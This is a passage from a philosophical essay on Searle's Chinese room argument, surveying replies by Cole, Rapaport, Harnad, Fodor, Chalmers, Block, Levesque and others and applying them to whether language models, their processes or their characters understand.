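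Rapaport lays out the argument Cole draws from this. The Chinese speaker is not the Korean speaker, since they know and believe different things. The operator stands in the same relation to each of them, so he is either both or neither. He can't be both, because then they would be the same person. He is therefore neither, and his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about what the Chinese speaker understands. Cole gives the same reason for denying that the speakers are the whole system. He also notes that a new operator could take over mid-conversation and the Chinese speaker would continue with the same memories.

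The example shows which things would understand if anything did. It cannot establish that anything does, because its first step infers from the answers that the two speakers are real individuals. Searle would say that there are no speakers, only two sets of marks that people outside read as speech. Cole himself concludes only that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, we should expect the operator not to share it.

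Rapaport accepts that something in the room understands, but disagrees with Cole about the operator. He thinks Cole is wrong to focus on identity, because the operator *implements* both speakers and is *identical* with neither. He argues that whatever implements an understander also understands, in a sense. Suppose a student follows complicated instructions for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both), but no one has told her what the instructions do. She is computing greatest common divisors without knowing it. Rapaport says the operator likewise understands Chinese without understanding that he does.

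This stretches the word "understand" a long way. The student computes greatest common divisors just by producing them, but understanding Chinese seems to require more than producing the right replies. A person who understands the Chinese for "The kitchen is on fire" will leave the building, but the operator who receives this note will look up the shapes and send out a suitable reply. If he understands the note, his understanding makes no difference to anything he himself believes or wants. It seems better to say, as Cole does, that any understanding of Chinese in the room is not his.

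Rapaport more usefully suggests that what understands is a *process*, meaning a program while it is running, rather than a program or a machine. He quotes a textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum that compares a process to a live animal and a program to a dead one. A process consists of the program plus a changing record of its current step and the values it is using. If the Chinese and Korean halves never exchange information, we can split that record in two, so there are two processes even though there is one operator and one rule book. If the halves began to share information, Rapaport expects that the system would eventually work out that it spoke both languages.

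### Harnad and Penrose defend Searle

Supporters of the virtual mind reply often accuse Searle of begging the question, and his defenders accuse them of the same. Both charges came up in an email debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that proponents of strong AI had always claimed that a mind arises at a higher level than the steps that produce it. In his view, Searle puts himself at the lower level, fails to find the mind there, and concludes that it does not exist. Perlis said he was not trying to prove that a second mind existed, but that Searle had to rule one out because he claimed to have refuted strong AI.

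Harnad replied that the argument derives something implausible from a theory that had looked plausible, which counts against the theory but does not disprove it. He granted that memorising symbols could conceivably create a second mind that the first was unaware of. But the known causes of multiple personality are more like early sexual abuse, and nobody has ever acquired an extra personality by learning a set of rules. For Harnad, a "virtual mind" is a system of symbols that people can consistently interpret *as if* it had a mind. He compared such a system to a simulated fire, which is not a fire.

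In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, Harnad (1990) accuses his opponents of projecting an interpretation onto something, as people do with tea leaves or dreams, and then defending it by reading still more out of the same thing. A program that can pass for a Chinese speaker will support such an interpretation indefinitely, so its answers can't help decide whether the interpretation is true. Harnad wanted a witness who could run the program and tell us honestly what it was like, and Searle had supplied one.

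Harnad is right that the virtual mind reply gives no positive reason to believe in the second mind. But the man in the room can report only on his own understanding, as Perlis said. Harnad's case therefore rests on his judgement that a second mind is too implausible to take seriously. People who already accept that a mind can consist of a running program will not share that judgement, and the story gives them no new reason to. The physicist Roger Penrose sided with Harnad. In his version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room is the size of India and Indians do the processing. He found it very implausible that the work could produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that did not affect the consciousness of a person carrying it out. That too is an intuition about an unfamiliar case, although many people share it.

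Hayes thought Searle was wrong for a different reason. In his view, the operator is not running the program. A computer's circuits cause it to take each step, but the operator reads the rules and decides to obey them, and he might give up. Hayes compared him to a programmer who works through code on paper to find a mistake, which is not the same as running it. If the operator did become a real implementation of the program, Hayes expected him to fall into a kind of coma while something else took over his body and spoke Chinese.

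The other participants in the symposium by Hayes and colleagues were not persuaded. Perlis said that a Macintosh can also put one program aside to work on another. Harnad asked what difference it makes whether a finger or a motor moves the beads of an abacus, if the beads go through the same positions. Block said that deciding to obey the rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. Block seems to be right. As long as the operator keeps to his decision, each mark he makes depends on the rules and the marks already there, and a change in either would have changed what he wrote. Hayes admitted that his notion of implementation was not yet exact. Hayes's reply would also be awkward for most supporters of strong AI, who usually say that it does not matter what carries out the steps.

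Harnad once asked whether a virtual mind inside him understands the mathematics that he does by rote. Christian Kaernbach tested a similar idea in a 2005 experiment. His participants learned rules for combining letters, first from a table and then by heart. He did not tell them that the letters stood for the numbers of a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. They mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters meant. To look for hidden knowledge, Kaernbach compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a second group who knew about the numbers. The two patterns were quite similar, but he could explain the similarity by the load on memory and the way one response prepares the next, so he found no evidence of hidden understanding.

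The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a negative result for the virtual mind reply, but it is weak evidence against the reply because supporters would have predicted the same result as Searle. The reply is about programs that can converse as a person does, and its supporters need not think that someone who memorizes a small table acquires a second mind.

### Weights, process or character?

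The same question arises about a language model, and the "it" in "it understands" could refer to at least three things. The first is the weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The second is the process that runs when a computer uses those weights to continue a text. The third is the character the user seems to be talking to, usually a helpful assistant with a name and a recognisable manner. An operator who worked through the arithmetic by hand would be none of these and could not report on any of them.

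A model's weights are the closest equivalent to Searle's rule book. When they sit unused on a disk, they do nothing, and by Rapaport's reasoning they understand nothing either. People say that a model "knows French" even when it isn't running, as they say it of someone who is asleep. But a sleeper wakes up as one person, while thousands of computers can run copies of the same weights at the same time, in conversations that have no access to one another.

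If one user mentions a burnt hamburger to a model that stores no notes about its users, that detail will not be available in a conversation with somebody else. The two conversations differ in their text so far and in the activations that the network computes from it. The text and activations are the changing record that Rapaport included in his definition of a process, so each conversation counts as a separate process, even when one machine handles both. The next message in a conversation may also go to a different machine, which needs only the weights and the text to continue, much as a new operator could take over Cole's room. A particular machine is therefore a poor candidate for what understands the conversation.

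The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ChatGPT and video-game characters as familiar models of virtual agents. But characters and processes don't match one to one. For example, a user can ask a language model for a dialogue between a woman who speaks only Chinese and a man who speaks only Korean. Like Cole's two speakers, these characters have incompatible knowledge, yet a single process writes both. This might seem to imply that there are two minds here in addition to the process.

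A novelist who knows both Chinese and Korean could write the same dialogue, and nobody would conclude that her characters were two more people. Her understanding of the languages is enough to explain both characters' lines. Cole's operator can't fill the novelist's role because he knows neither language, and Cole's program can't either, since its two halves share nothing. A language model is closer to the novelist. The same weights produce both characters' lines, and the process can translate the woman's lines for the man whenever the user asks, although in the story she knows no Korean. If anything understands that dialogue, the process that writes both parts is a better candidate than either character.

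The assistant is a harder case than a character in a story, because developers train the model to produce it in almost every conversation. The process also uses most of what the assistant appears to know about hamburgers for other characters, so there is often no need to choose whether to attribute that knowledge to the assistant or to the process. The choice matters when a user tells the model to play a ship's captain and then asks Cole's question, "How tall are you?" The model may answer "six foot two", which is true of the captain in the story but of nothing else in the system. Harnad's warning about the hall of mirrors applies most strongly to characters like this one, because the text alone determines what the captain is like, and asking him further questions only produces more text.

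## Would a body or a simulated brain make a difference?

To the operator, the Chinese word for "hamburger" is only a shape on paper, whereas most people have seen, cooked or eaten a hamburger. Many critics who accept that the room understands nothing blame this lack of contact with the world. In what Searle calls the robot reply, they propose putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and program-controlled arms and legs. The robot could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink, and so might learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does. Other critics would leave the computer where it is but change its program to copy the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain.

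### A camera and a pair of arms

Searle points out that supporters of the robot reply have already given up strong AI, because they think understanding requires causal relations with the outside world as well as a program. He then imagines the operator inside the robot. Some of the symbols the operator receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but nobody has told him this. He has more symbols to match but still doesn't know what they mean. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

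Searle again infers that the whole machine lacks what the operator lacks, and the robot makes this inference look less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "I see you!", whereas the operator, asked by telephone in English, would mention the same four walls. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, the operator would not be guilty of homicide. Like Cole's questions about height and breakfast, these examples show only that if anything sees or acts here, it isn't the operator.

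The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the robot reply in his 1980 commentary. He agreed that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought a symbol could be about hamburgers if it had the right causal connection to them, regardless of what the operator knew. Nobody could yet say what the right connection was. Fodor thought a connection that ran through a little man in the robot's head was clearly the wrong one, but that this did not show every other connection would fail.

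Searle answered with a dilemma. Suppose that egg foo yung causes the symbol for egg foo yung to appear, by whatever route. If the operator doesn't learn the symbol's meaning from this, the connection adds nothing. If he does, his understanding depends on something extra, such as his awareness of the connection.

This works against Fodor only if the operator is the one who has to interpret the symbol. When a diner recognises egg foo yung, none of her brain cells is aware of what made it fire, and she may know nothing about the route from her eyes to her visual cortex. So awareness of the causal route can't be a general requirement for meaning. Searle's better point is that Fodor could not say which causal connections give a symbol its meaning. Fodor wrote extensively on that question in the following years, but by 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he had moved away from his version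 of the robot reply. He now argued that the operator does not run the program, because the operator comes between each symbol and its effect. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received.

Searle and his critics also disagreed about where meaning comes from. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an isolated brain in a vat, living in a virtual world supplied by a computer, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words would not refer to brains or vats. Searle thought that such a brain could have exactly the same mental states as he did, though most of its beliefs would be false. In his view, light from a tree sets off a series of events in his brain that ends in a visual experience, and the same brain events would give him that experience as a hallucination if there were no tree. Someone who agrees with Searle will therefore not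 expect a camera to supply meaning, whereas someone who agrees with Putnam will think the sealed room lacked an essential connection to the world.

Some critics thought that the operator might learn Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and acted in the world among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. Searle admitted that this could happen, for example if a rule required him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign. But Searle could describe the case so that the operator never sees what the symbols do. And if the operator did work out the meanings, he would be using his ordinary human intelligence, which the computer does not have.

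### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meanings of symbols could belong to a system itself and not just to the people who interpret it. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one meaningless string of shapes leads only to another. He thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient languages do something similar with the help of their first language and their knowledge of the world. Without that help, he thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, and he said this was closer to the task facing a purely symbolic model of the mind. He added that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that language models have made much more important.

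Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Harnad did not think that one could simply plug a finished symbol system into a camera, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the problem. He proposed building upwards from the senses:

1. The system forms "iconic representations", which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sense organs. By comparing two of them, it can judge how alike two horses look. But this does not tell it that they are horses, because the many shapes of horses blend into those of other animals.
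2. It then forms "categorical representations", which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these from examples, with feedback about the right names. The name "horse" is then connected to horses.
3. Finally, it combines grounded names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

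Harnad thought that the rest of a language could inherit its grounding in the same way. This is easier to believe for "zebra" than for "debt" or "unless", which don't obviously break down into things we can see. He also denied that the first two stages give the system any meanings. An iconic representation doesn't mean a horse any more than a photograph does, and a name that the system reliably produces when it sees a horse is only a label until the system can combine it with other names to make statements.

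This design has the advantage that the operator can't carry out all of it himself, because forming an analogue copy of the light on a sensor is a physical process, not matching shapes according to rules. But if a camera first turns the scene into numbers, the operator can do the rest by hand, including the neural network's arithmetic. Harnad therefore has to count the sensors as part of what understands, which he can easily do because he is not defending strong AI. Harnad proposed testing whether such a system could recognise and describe the things its symbols refer to, and admitted that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning".

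### Which cause is a word about?

Contact with the world may not be enough to fix what a word refers to, because each use of a word has many causes. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) notes that a use of the word "gold" is causally related to things such as jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fake gold, but doesn't refer to them. Pointing has the same problem, since someone who points at a cat also points at an animal, a colour and possibly a flea. Following Putnam's later work, Müller argues that "gold" refers to the metal because the speaker intends to refer to it.

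Müller uses this to pose a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer. If the computer works with symbols that already have meaning, then some meanings must be innate. If its symbols are meaningless at first, it has no intentions or desires, so it can't do what is needed to give them meaning. He thinks Searle gave the operator too many abilities that a computer lacks, since the operator understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. Müller accepts that the operator's ignorance doesn't prove that the whole system fails to understand, but he thinks anyone who believes the system does understand now has to explain how.

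An intention to refer to gold is itself about gold, which is a problem for this argument. If everything with meaning got it from an earlier intention, infants could never begin to mean anything either, unless they were born with meanings. Müller suggests that the missing ingredient is something non-computational, perhaps desire. But a baby's desire for milk is about milk, and that also needs explaining.

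Correction could partly determine what a symbol refers to without any prior intention. A neural network that receives an error signal whenever it labels a donkey "horse" will learn to respond to what distinguishes horses rather than to the stable or the light. Müller could say that the meaning comes from the trainer, who intends the word to refer to horses. But natural selection can correct animals without a trainer, since a frog that keeps snapping at shadows goes hungry. It remains doubtful whether correction can pick out a single cause, because the frog's behaviour might be about flies, food, or any small dark thing that moves.

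### Water pipes and a gymnasium

In the brain simulator reply, a program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story in Chinese and answering questions about it. Supporters argue that if we deny that this machine understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle found this an odd reply from believers in strong AI, because he had taken their main idea to be that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works.

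Searle then replaced the computer with a system of water pipes operated by a man. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and the man looks up in a rule book which valves to open. When he has opened the right ones, the answers in Chinese come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the objection that the two together do, he replies that the man could in principle carry out the whole process in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

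The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the operator's report matters much less here, because he is only helping a physical system to run. Searle relies mainly on the intuition that plumbing does not understand anything. Kurzweil replied that the same reasoning could be used against brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are just as meaningless in themselves. The water pipes are therefore a good test of how strange a system one will accept as understanding, but they give little independent evidence that the simulator does not understand.

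In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks, which the Churchlands hoped would succeed where rule-based programs had failed. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the network's nodes and connections. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle said the system as a whole had no way to learn what any Chinese word means. In the gym, as in Block's nation of telephone callers, no one person carries out every step. Copeland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thought the mistake of reasoning from part to whole was "even more glaring here". The Churchlands answered that no neuron in their brains understood English either. They calculated that the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people to match a brain, more than the populations of ten thousand Earths, and said such a system might be a large, slow brain.

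The combination reply describes a robot that behaves just like a person, with a computer in its skull that simulates every synapse. Searle agrees that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that this robot had intentionality, if we knew nothing more about it. But he says the belief would rest on the robot's appearance and behaviour, not its program. If we learned that a man inside was matching symbols by rules, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He says we attribute mental states to dogs and apes partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us.

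It's unclear why learning how the robot works should change our view of whether it has a mind. If a complete mechanical explanation of behaviour were enough to rule out a mind, a complete neuroscience would rule out human minds too. Searle can reply that we already know brains produce understanding, whereas we don't know this about the robot. That is a reason for doubt, but to conclude that the robot has no mind, we would already have to accept that running a program isn't enough to produce one.

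### Replacing one neuron at a time

The best argument for functionalism starts with someone who certainly understands language. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined gradually replacing a person's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on speaking exactly as before but, if Searle was right, would eventually stop meaning anything by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts this to the Chinese room by imagining Otto, whose neurons are failing from a disease. When one fails, surgeons replace it with an artificial neuron linked by radio to the operator in the room. A light comes on when neighbouring cells stimulate the device, and the operator follows his rules to work switches that make it release the right chemicals. As the disease spreads, the operator takes over more and more neurons, but the rest of the world notices no difference. Would Otto notice, and if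 so, when?

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers turned the replacement story into an argument about conscious experience. He asks us to suppose that the person has no experience once every neuron has been replaced, even though each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Her experience might vanish suddenly with one tiny replacement, which would be unlike anything else we know about nature. Or it might fade gradually. Halfway through, she might have only a pale pink experience when looking at a bright red shirt, but she would still say and judge that she was seeing bright red, because the organisation that produces her judgements would not have changed. She would be rational and attentive but completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience would not fade. His claim is about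 the laws of nature in our world, since he accepts that a silicon copy without experience is *logically* possible.

Searle had discussed a similar case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He thought the mind might survive the replacement, but he also described a patient who goes blind while his own voice, outside his control, reports seeing a red object. Chalmers objected that something in the brain would have to produce the patient's horrified thoughts, and a brain with unchanged organisation could not produce extra thoughts. This seems right, unless thoughts can appear or disappear without any change in what the brain's parts do.

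Searle could better resist the argument by rejecting Chalmers's assumption that the patient's judgements stay the same while her experience fades. For Searle, a judgement is an intentional state, so it needs the brain's causal powers just as much as experience does. Her judgements might therefore fade too, until there was only a body making the right sounds and nobody left to be mistaken. Chalmers showed that a different outcome is implausible, in which the patient is mistaken about her own experience. Searle would still have to explain what it is like, at the halfway stage, to half-mean what one says.

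Searle could also accept that Otto's mind survives and say that the chips must have the right causal powers. He had already accepted something similar in reply to John Haugeland, who imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons are coated so that they can't make each other fire. Instead, a demon stimulates each neuron at the right moment. Searle agreed that she would still understand Chinese, because the demon reproduces the causes rather than merely describing them. But he said that her neurons still had the right powers and just needed help, and he could not say that of Otto once all his neurons had been replaced.

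Even if Otto still understands at the end, that alone does not show that an ordinary computer could. His artificial neurons act on one another through physical signals, while a computer simulation changes numbers that *represent* neurons. Chalmers argues that the computer's circuits can have the same pattern of causes as the brain. Searle would say this is only the "formal shadow" of what the brain does.

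### What biological naturalism says

Searle held a view he called biological naturalism, which says that brain processes cause all mental phenomena, from tickles to abstract thoughts, and that these phenomena are higher-level features of the brain, as liquidity is a feature of water. He argued that because brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. He did not say that only brains, or only living things, can have those powers. In *Can Computers Think?* he compared this to engines. If a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same needs at least as much power.

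Critics complained that Searle never said what the brain's special powers were. He described the requirement of equal causal powers as a "trivial consequence" of the fact that brains produce intentionality. It is trivial if "equal" means only that the other thing can also produce intentionality, but then it excludes nothing, because a silicon chip that can produce a mind has the required power. We can measure an engine's power without looking at the car's speed, but nobody knows what the equivalent measurement would be for a brain.

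This vagueness barely weakens Searle's main argument, which is only that running a program does not guarantee the right powers, whatever they are. It does more to weaken his claim that water pipes and toilet paper evidently lack them. He called this an empirical claim, but nobody could test it without some idea of what to look for. John Marshall asked how Searle could ever know that he had built a silicon mind unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with ours, which is the kind of description functionalists are trying to find.

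Fodor also doubted that the brain's material could explain intentionality. He could see how a causal connection to a tree might help make a thought be about that tree, but not how being made of hydrocarbons could. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988) that Searle relied on intuition in treating brain tissue as more suitable than silicon or metal. Advances in science have changed such intuitions before and could again. But her point does not favour silicon either. If intuition is a poor guide, experiments will have to settle which materials work.

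According to the "many mansions" reply, engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires. Searle's only objection was that this redefines AI as anything that artificially produces thought. He thought the original claim was interesting because it was precise.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living creatures, a stronger claim than Searle's. One of his reasons is that we can separate a computer's program from its hardware, whereas activity in the brain continually changes the cells that carry it out. Another is that a program takes the same steps however long the pauses between them, but processes in the brain depend on continuous changes in real time. Seth also thinks that a brain's most basic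 task is to keep its body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. He suggests that conscious experience arises from this task and may be rooted in metabolism, the process by which cells constantly rebuild themselves.

Such details also raise a problem for the replacement story. Rosa Cao argued in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022) that if we take the brain's workings seriously, few other materials may be able to do the same job. Besides passing on electrical pulses, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes, and to changes in temperature and energy supply. An artificial part that copied all of this might have to be very like a living cell. Chalmers could still be right that a replacement preserving the brain's organisation would preserve the mind, but perhaps no silicon chip could preserve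 that organisation. A functionalist will answer that not every influence on a neuron matters to the mind, since people with a mild fever remain conscious.

Chalmers rejected biological requirements in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), arguing that how the parts are connected matters, not what they are made of. Functionalists can also try to account for the features on Seth's list. A program that flies a drone has to act in real time, and a robot can monitor its battery and repair its own joints. Seth can reply that a starving cell is about to fall apart, while a robot with a low battery is not. Evidence that would settle this is hard to find because every creature we are confident is conscious is also alive. Being alive isn't enough by itself, since bacteria have a metabolism and few people think they are conscious.

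Even if Seth is right about consciousness, computers might still understand language. Searle came to link understanding closely with consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the two can be separated. A program might understand Chinese without being conscious, and a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language. Seth's reasons apply most naturally to states like hunger and pain, which help keep a body alive. It is much less clear why understanding the Chinese word for "hamburger" would require a metabolism.

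## Can we trust the intuition that nothing in the room understands?

Much of Searle's case rests on the intuitions that the operator understands no Chinese, that his scraps of paper don't change this, and that water pipes understand nothing. Ned Block wrote in his 1980 commentary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought other considerations could override such intuitions. For example, if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people, we might have to revise our concept of understanding to fit them.

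### What the story leaves out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", meaning a story built to produce a particular reaction. He argued that it hides how complex the program would have to be. Readers react to a picture of a man, a book and some slips of paper, but a program that could talk about anything would need a huge store of knowledge and many layers of rules for using it.

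Searle answers that the contents of the rule book make no difference. He wrote that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", they won't be enough, because a person could follow them without understanding anything. This is convincing about the operator, since a longer rule book wouldn't help him understand Chinese. It is less convincing about the whole system. Ten neurons understand nothing, yet some 86 billion of them, suitably connected, make up a brain that can understand Chinese. The amount of organisation matters in brains, so Searle needs a reason why it could never matter in programs. His reason is the third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, but he had offered the Chinese room story as support for that axiom.

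In 1984 David Cole reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of being doused with chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. Such neurons, he argued, would find it very implausible that their joint activity produced a mind that understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that Cole knew no English. Steven Pinker makes a similar point with a science fiction story about aliens who can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The neurons and the aliens would find their conclusions as obvious as Searle finds his, and they would be wrong. These examples show that such intuitions can mislead, but they don't show that Searle's does.

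Larry Hauser objected to Searle's reliance on the operator's own report. He accused Searle of moving from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", and compared this to Descartes, who inferred that he could exist without a body from being able to imagine himself without one. Perhaps the operator does understand Chinese but lacks the usual awareness of it. This is hard to accept, because his ignorance also shows in what he can't do. Given a Chinese menu and no rule book, he couldn't point to the hamburger. The intuition that the operator doesn't understand Chinese therefore has independent support, but nothing comparable supports the same intuition about the system, which would pass any test that used Chinese.

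### Four thousand years for one token

Several critics blame the intuition on the room's slowness. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, since a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to react is not intelligent in any practical sense. Pinker borrowed the Churchlands' luminous room, in which a man moves a magnet too slowly for us to see light. He thought Searle had similarly slowed down a computation until we no longer think of it as understanding.

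Suppose the operator runs a language model with 70 billion weights, smaller than the one considered earlier. Producing one token then takes about 140 billion multiplications and additions. At one operation per second, with no breaks, he would need about 4,400 years to produce that token.

The operator would also have to process the question before starting his answer. Searle's story about the burnt hamburger and the question of whether the man ate it come to roughly fifty tokens. Each token takes about the same amount of work, so the operator would work for some 220,000 years before writing the first word of his reply. A present-day AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so the operator is too slow by about the same factor as the man with the magnet.

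These numbers remove an advantage that Searle's version had over Dneprov's story about a stadium of students. In Searle's version, one person carries out every step and can then tell us whether he understood. But it would take about 5,500 operators, each working for forty years without sleeping, to reach the first word of the answer. None would see more than a small fraction of the calculation, so it would be no surprise that none understood it. Nobody has ever been in a position remotely like the one Searle asks us to imagine, and our confidence about it comes from much smaller cases.

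The numbers do not refute the argument, though. Searle can stipulate an operator who is immortal and works as fast as a chip. He regarded slowness as irrelevant anyway, and his opponents' own position supports him. Strong AI is the view that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, and a program run slowly is still the same program. A critic who says the room fails to understand because it is slow has added a condition to strong AI, as supporters of the robot reply did. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, a critic of Searle's argument, agreed that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

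The calculation also doesn't show whether the same model understands anything when it runs on a fast chip. It is a reason to distrust our intuition that nothing in the room understands, but not a reason to believe that something does.

### How do we know that other people understand?

We judge from how our friends talk and act that they understand us, almost always without inspecting their brains. According to the other minds reply, we should apply the same standard to computers and conclude that a program understands if it answers as well as a friend does.

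Searle thought this worth only a short response. He was asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we find out that they do. He argued that we must be attributing more than a computation and its output, because the room has both without understanding. "It is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia," he added, meaning that we shouldn't pretend to have no mental states of our own. In his view, cognitive science has to assume that minds exist and that we can know about them, just as physics has to assume the same about physical objects.

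The distinction is sound. A doctor can recognise measles by the rash, but the rash is not the disease and might have another cause. Before she dismisses it as a sign of measles, though, she should have some idea what else caused it. Searle's alternative explanation for good answers is symbol manipulation, but, as with the robot in the combination reply, this discounts them as evidence of understanding only if we already accept his conclusion. The other minds reply therefore doesn't refute Searle, but good answers remain evidence of understanding for anyone who doubts his third axiom.

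If visitors from another planet learned Chinese and discussed our novels with us, most people would conclude, without examining the visitors' insides, that they understood Chinese. Searle said that whether Martians have minds is an empirical question, but he gave no test for answering it, and if conversation isn't good enough evidence, it is hard to say what would be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an argument from evolution. Philosophers use the word "zombies" for imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no conscious experience. If real understanding requires experience, zombies don't understand English, although nobody can tell them from people who do. Predators and mates couldn't tell either, so natural selection could never have favoured understanding over its imitation. There then seems to be no difference between the two. This inference is too hasty, because natural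 selection also can't favour one of two kinds of heart that pump equally well, yet the hearts still differ and we have one kind rather than the other.

Herbert Simon, whose plain statement of strong AI Searle had admired, returned to the subject in 2002 with a co-author, Eisenstadt. They conceded that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the claim that any program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands, but they defended "empirical strong AI", which says only that a program can meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. They even thought it was easier to show that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works. That was reasonable for programs that people had written line by line, but it is much harder to say about a language model.

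Asking an AI system whether it understands doesn't help. In 2024, ChatGPT answered yes when asked if it understood English words, but when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that the argument did apply and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Developers can train a model to give either answer, so both are weak evidence of whether it understands.

### Looking answers up and working them out

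Some ways of producing good answers clearly involve no understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could be typed in, say, an hour. There are finitely many, because a person can type only so much in that time. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence.

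Block was defending a view he called psychologism, which says that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent. He distinguished this view from prejudice in favour of human brains. Suppose we trade with Martians and enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds use quite different methods from ours, as two engineers might solve the same problem differently. It would be "crude human chauvinism", he wrote, to decide that they weren't intelligent after all.

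Block's machine supports Searle's case against the Turing test but not his claim about programs in general. The machine lacks intelligence because of how it gets its answers, so a program with a better method might still be intelligent. Some philosophers deny that the machine's behaviour is faultless. The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

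In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque attacked Searle's answer to the systems reply by distinguishing between looking up an answer and working it out. Searle had said that the operator could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque pointed out that this depends on the book. If it were a Chinese course with an English dictionary, memorising it would teach the operator Chinese. Levesque imagined a simpler case, the Summation Room, where a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must hand back their sums.

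Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on until he reaches an entry that gives the sum. Levesque agrees that a man who did this would not be adding, even if he had memorised the book. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a table for two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009.

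Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains four procedures:

1. To combine two digits, find them in a ten-by-ten table and read off a two-digit number between 00 and 18.
2. To combine a digit with a three-digit number, use the table three times. With 7 and 058, look up 7 and 8 to get 15. Look up the 1 from that result with the 5 to get 06, and then 0 with 0 to get 00. The answer is 065.
3. To deal with a column of twenty digits, start with whatever was carried and apply the second procedure to each digit in turn.
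4. To deal with the whole list, work through the columns from right to left. Write down the last digit of each result and carry the rest.

Levesque says that a man who learns Book B really can add, even if he has never heard of numbers and doesn't know he is adding. Levesque suspects that, similarly, any book small enough to exist and good enough to keep up an unrestricted conversation would teach Chinese to whoever memorised it. If so, Searle is wrong that an operator who memorised the book still wouldn't understand Chinese.

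The comparison fails at this last step, for the same reason as Rapaport's comparison with the student who computes greatest common divisors. A man can add without knowing what the digits stand for, but he can't understand Chinese without knowing what the words stand for. Searle wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Levesque does show that the rule book can't be a table, so anyone who feels that nothing in the room understands because the operator is only looking things up is imagining a book that couldn't exist.

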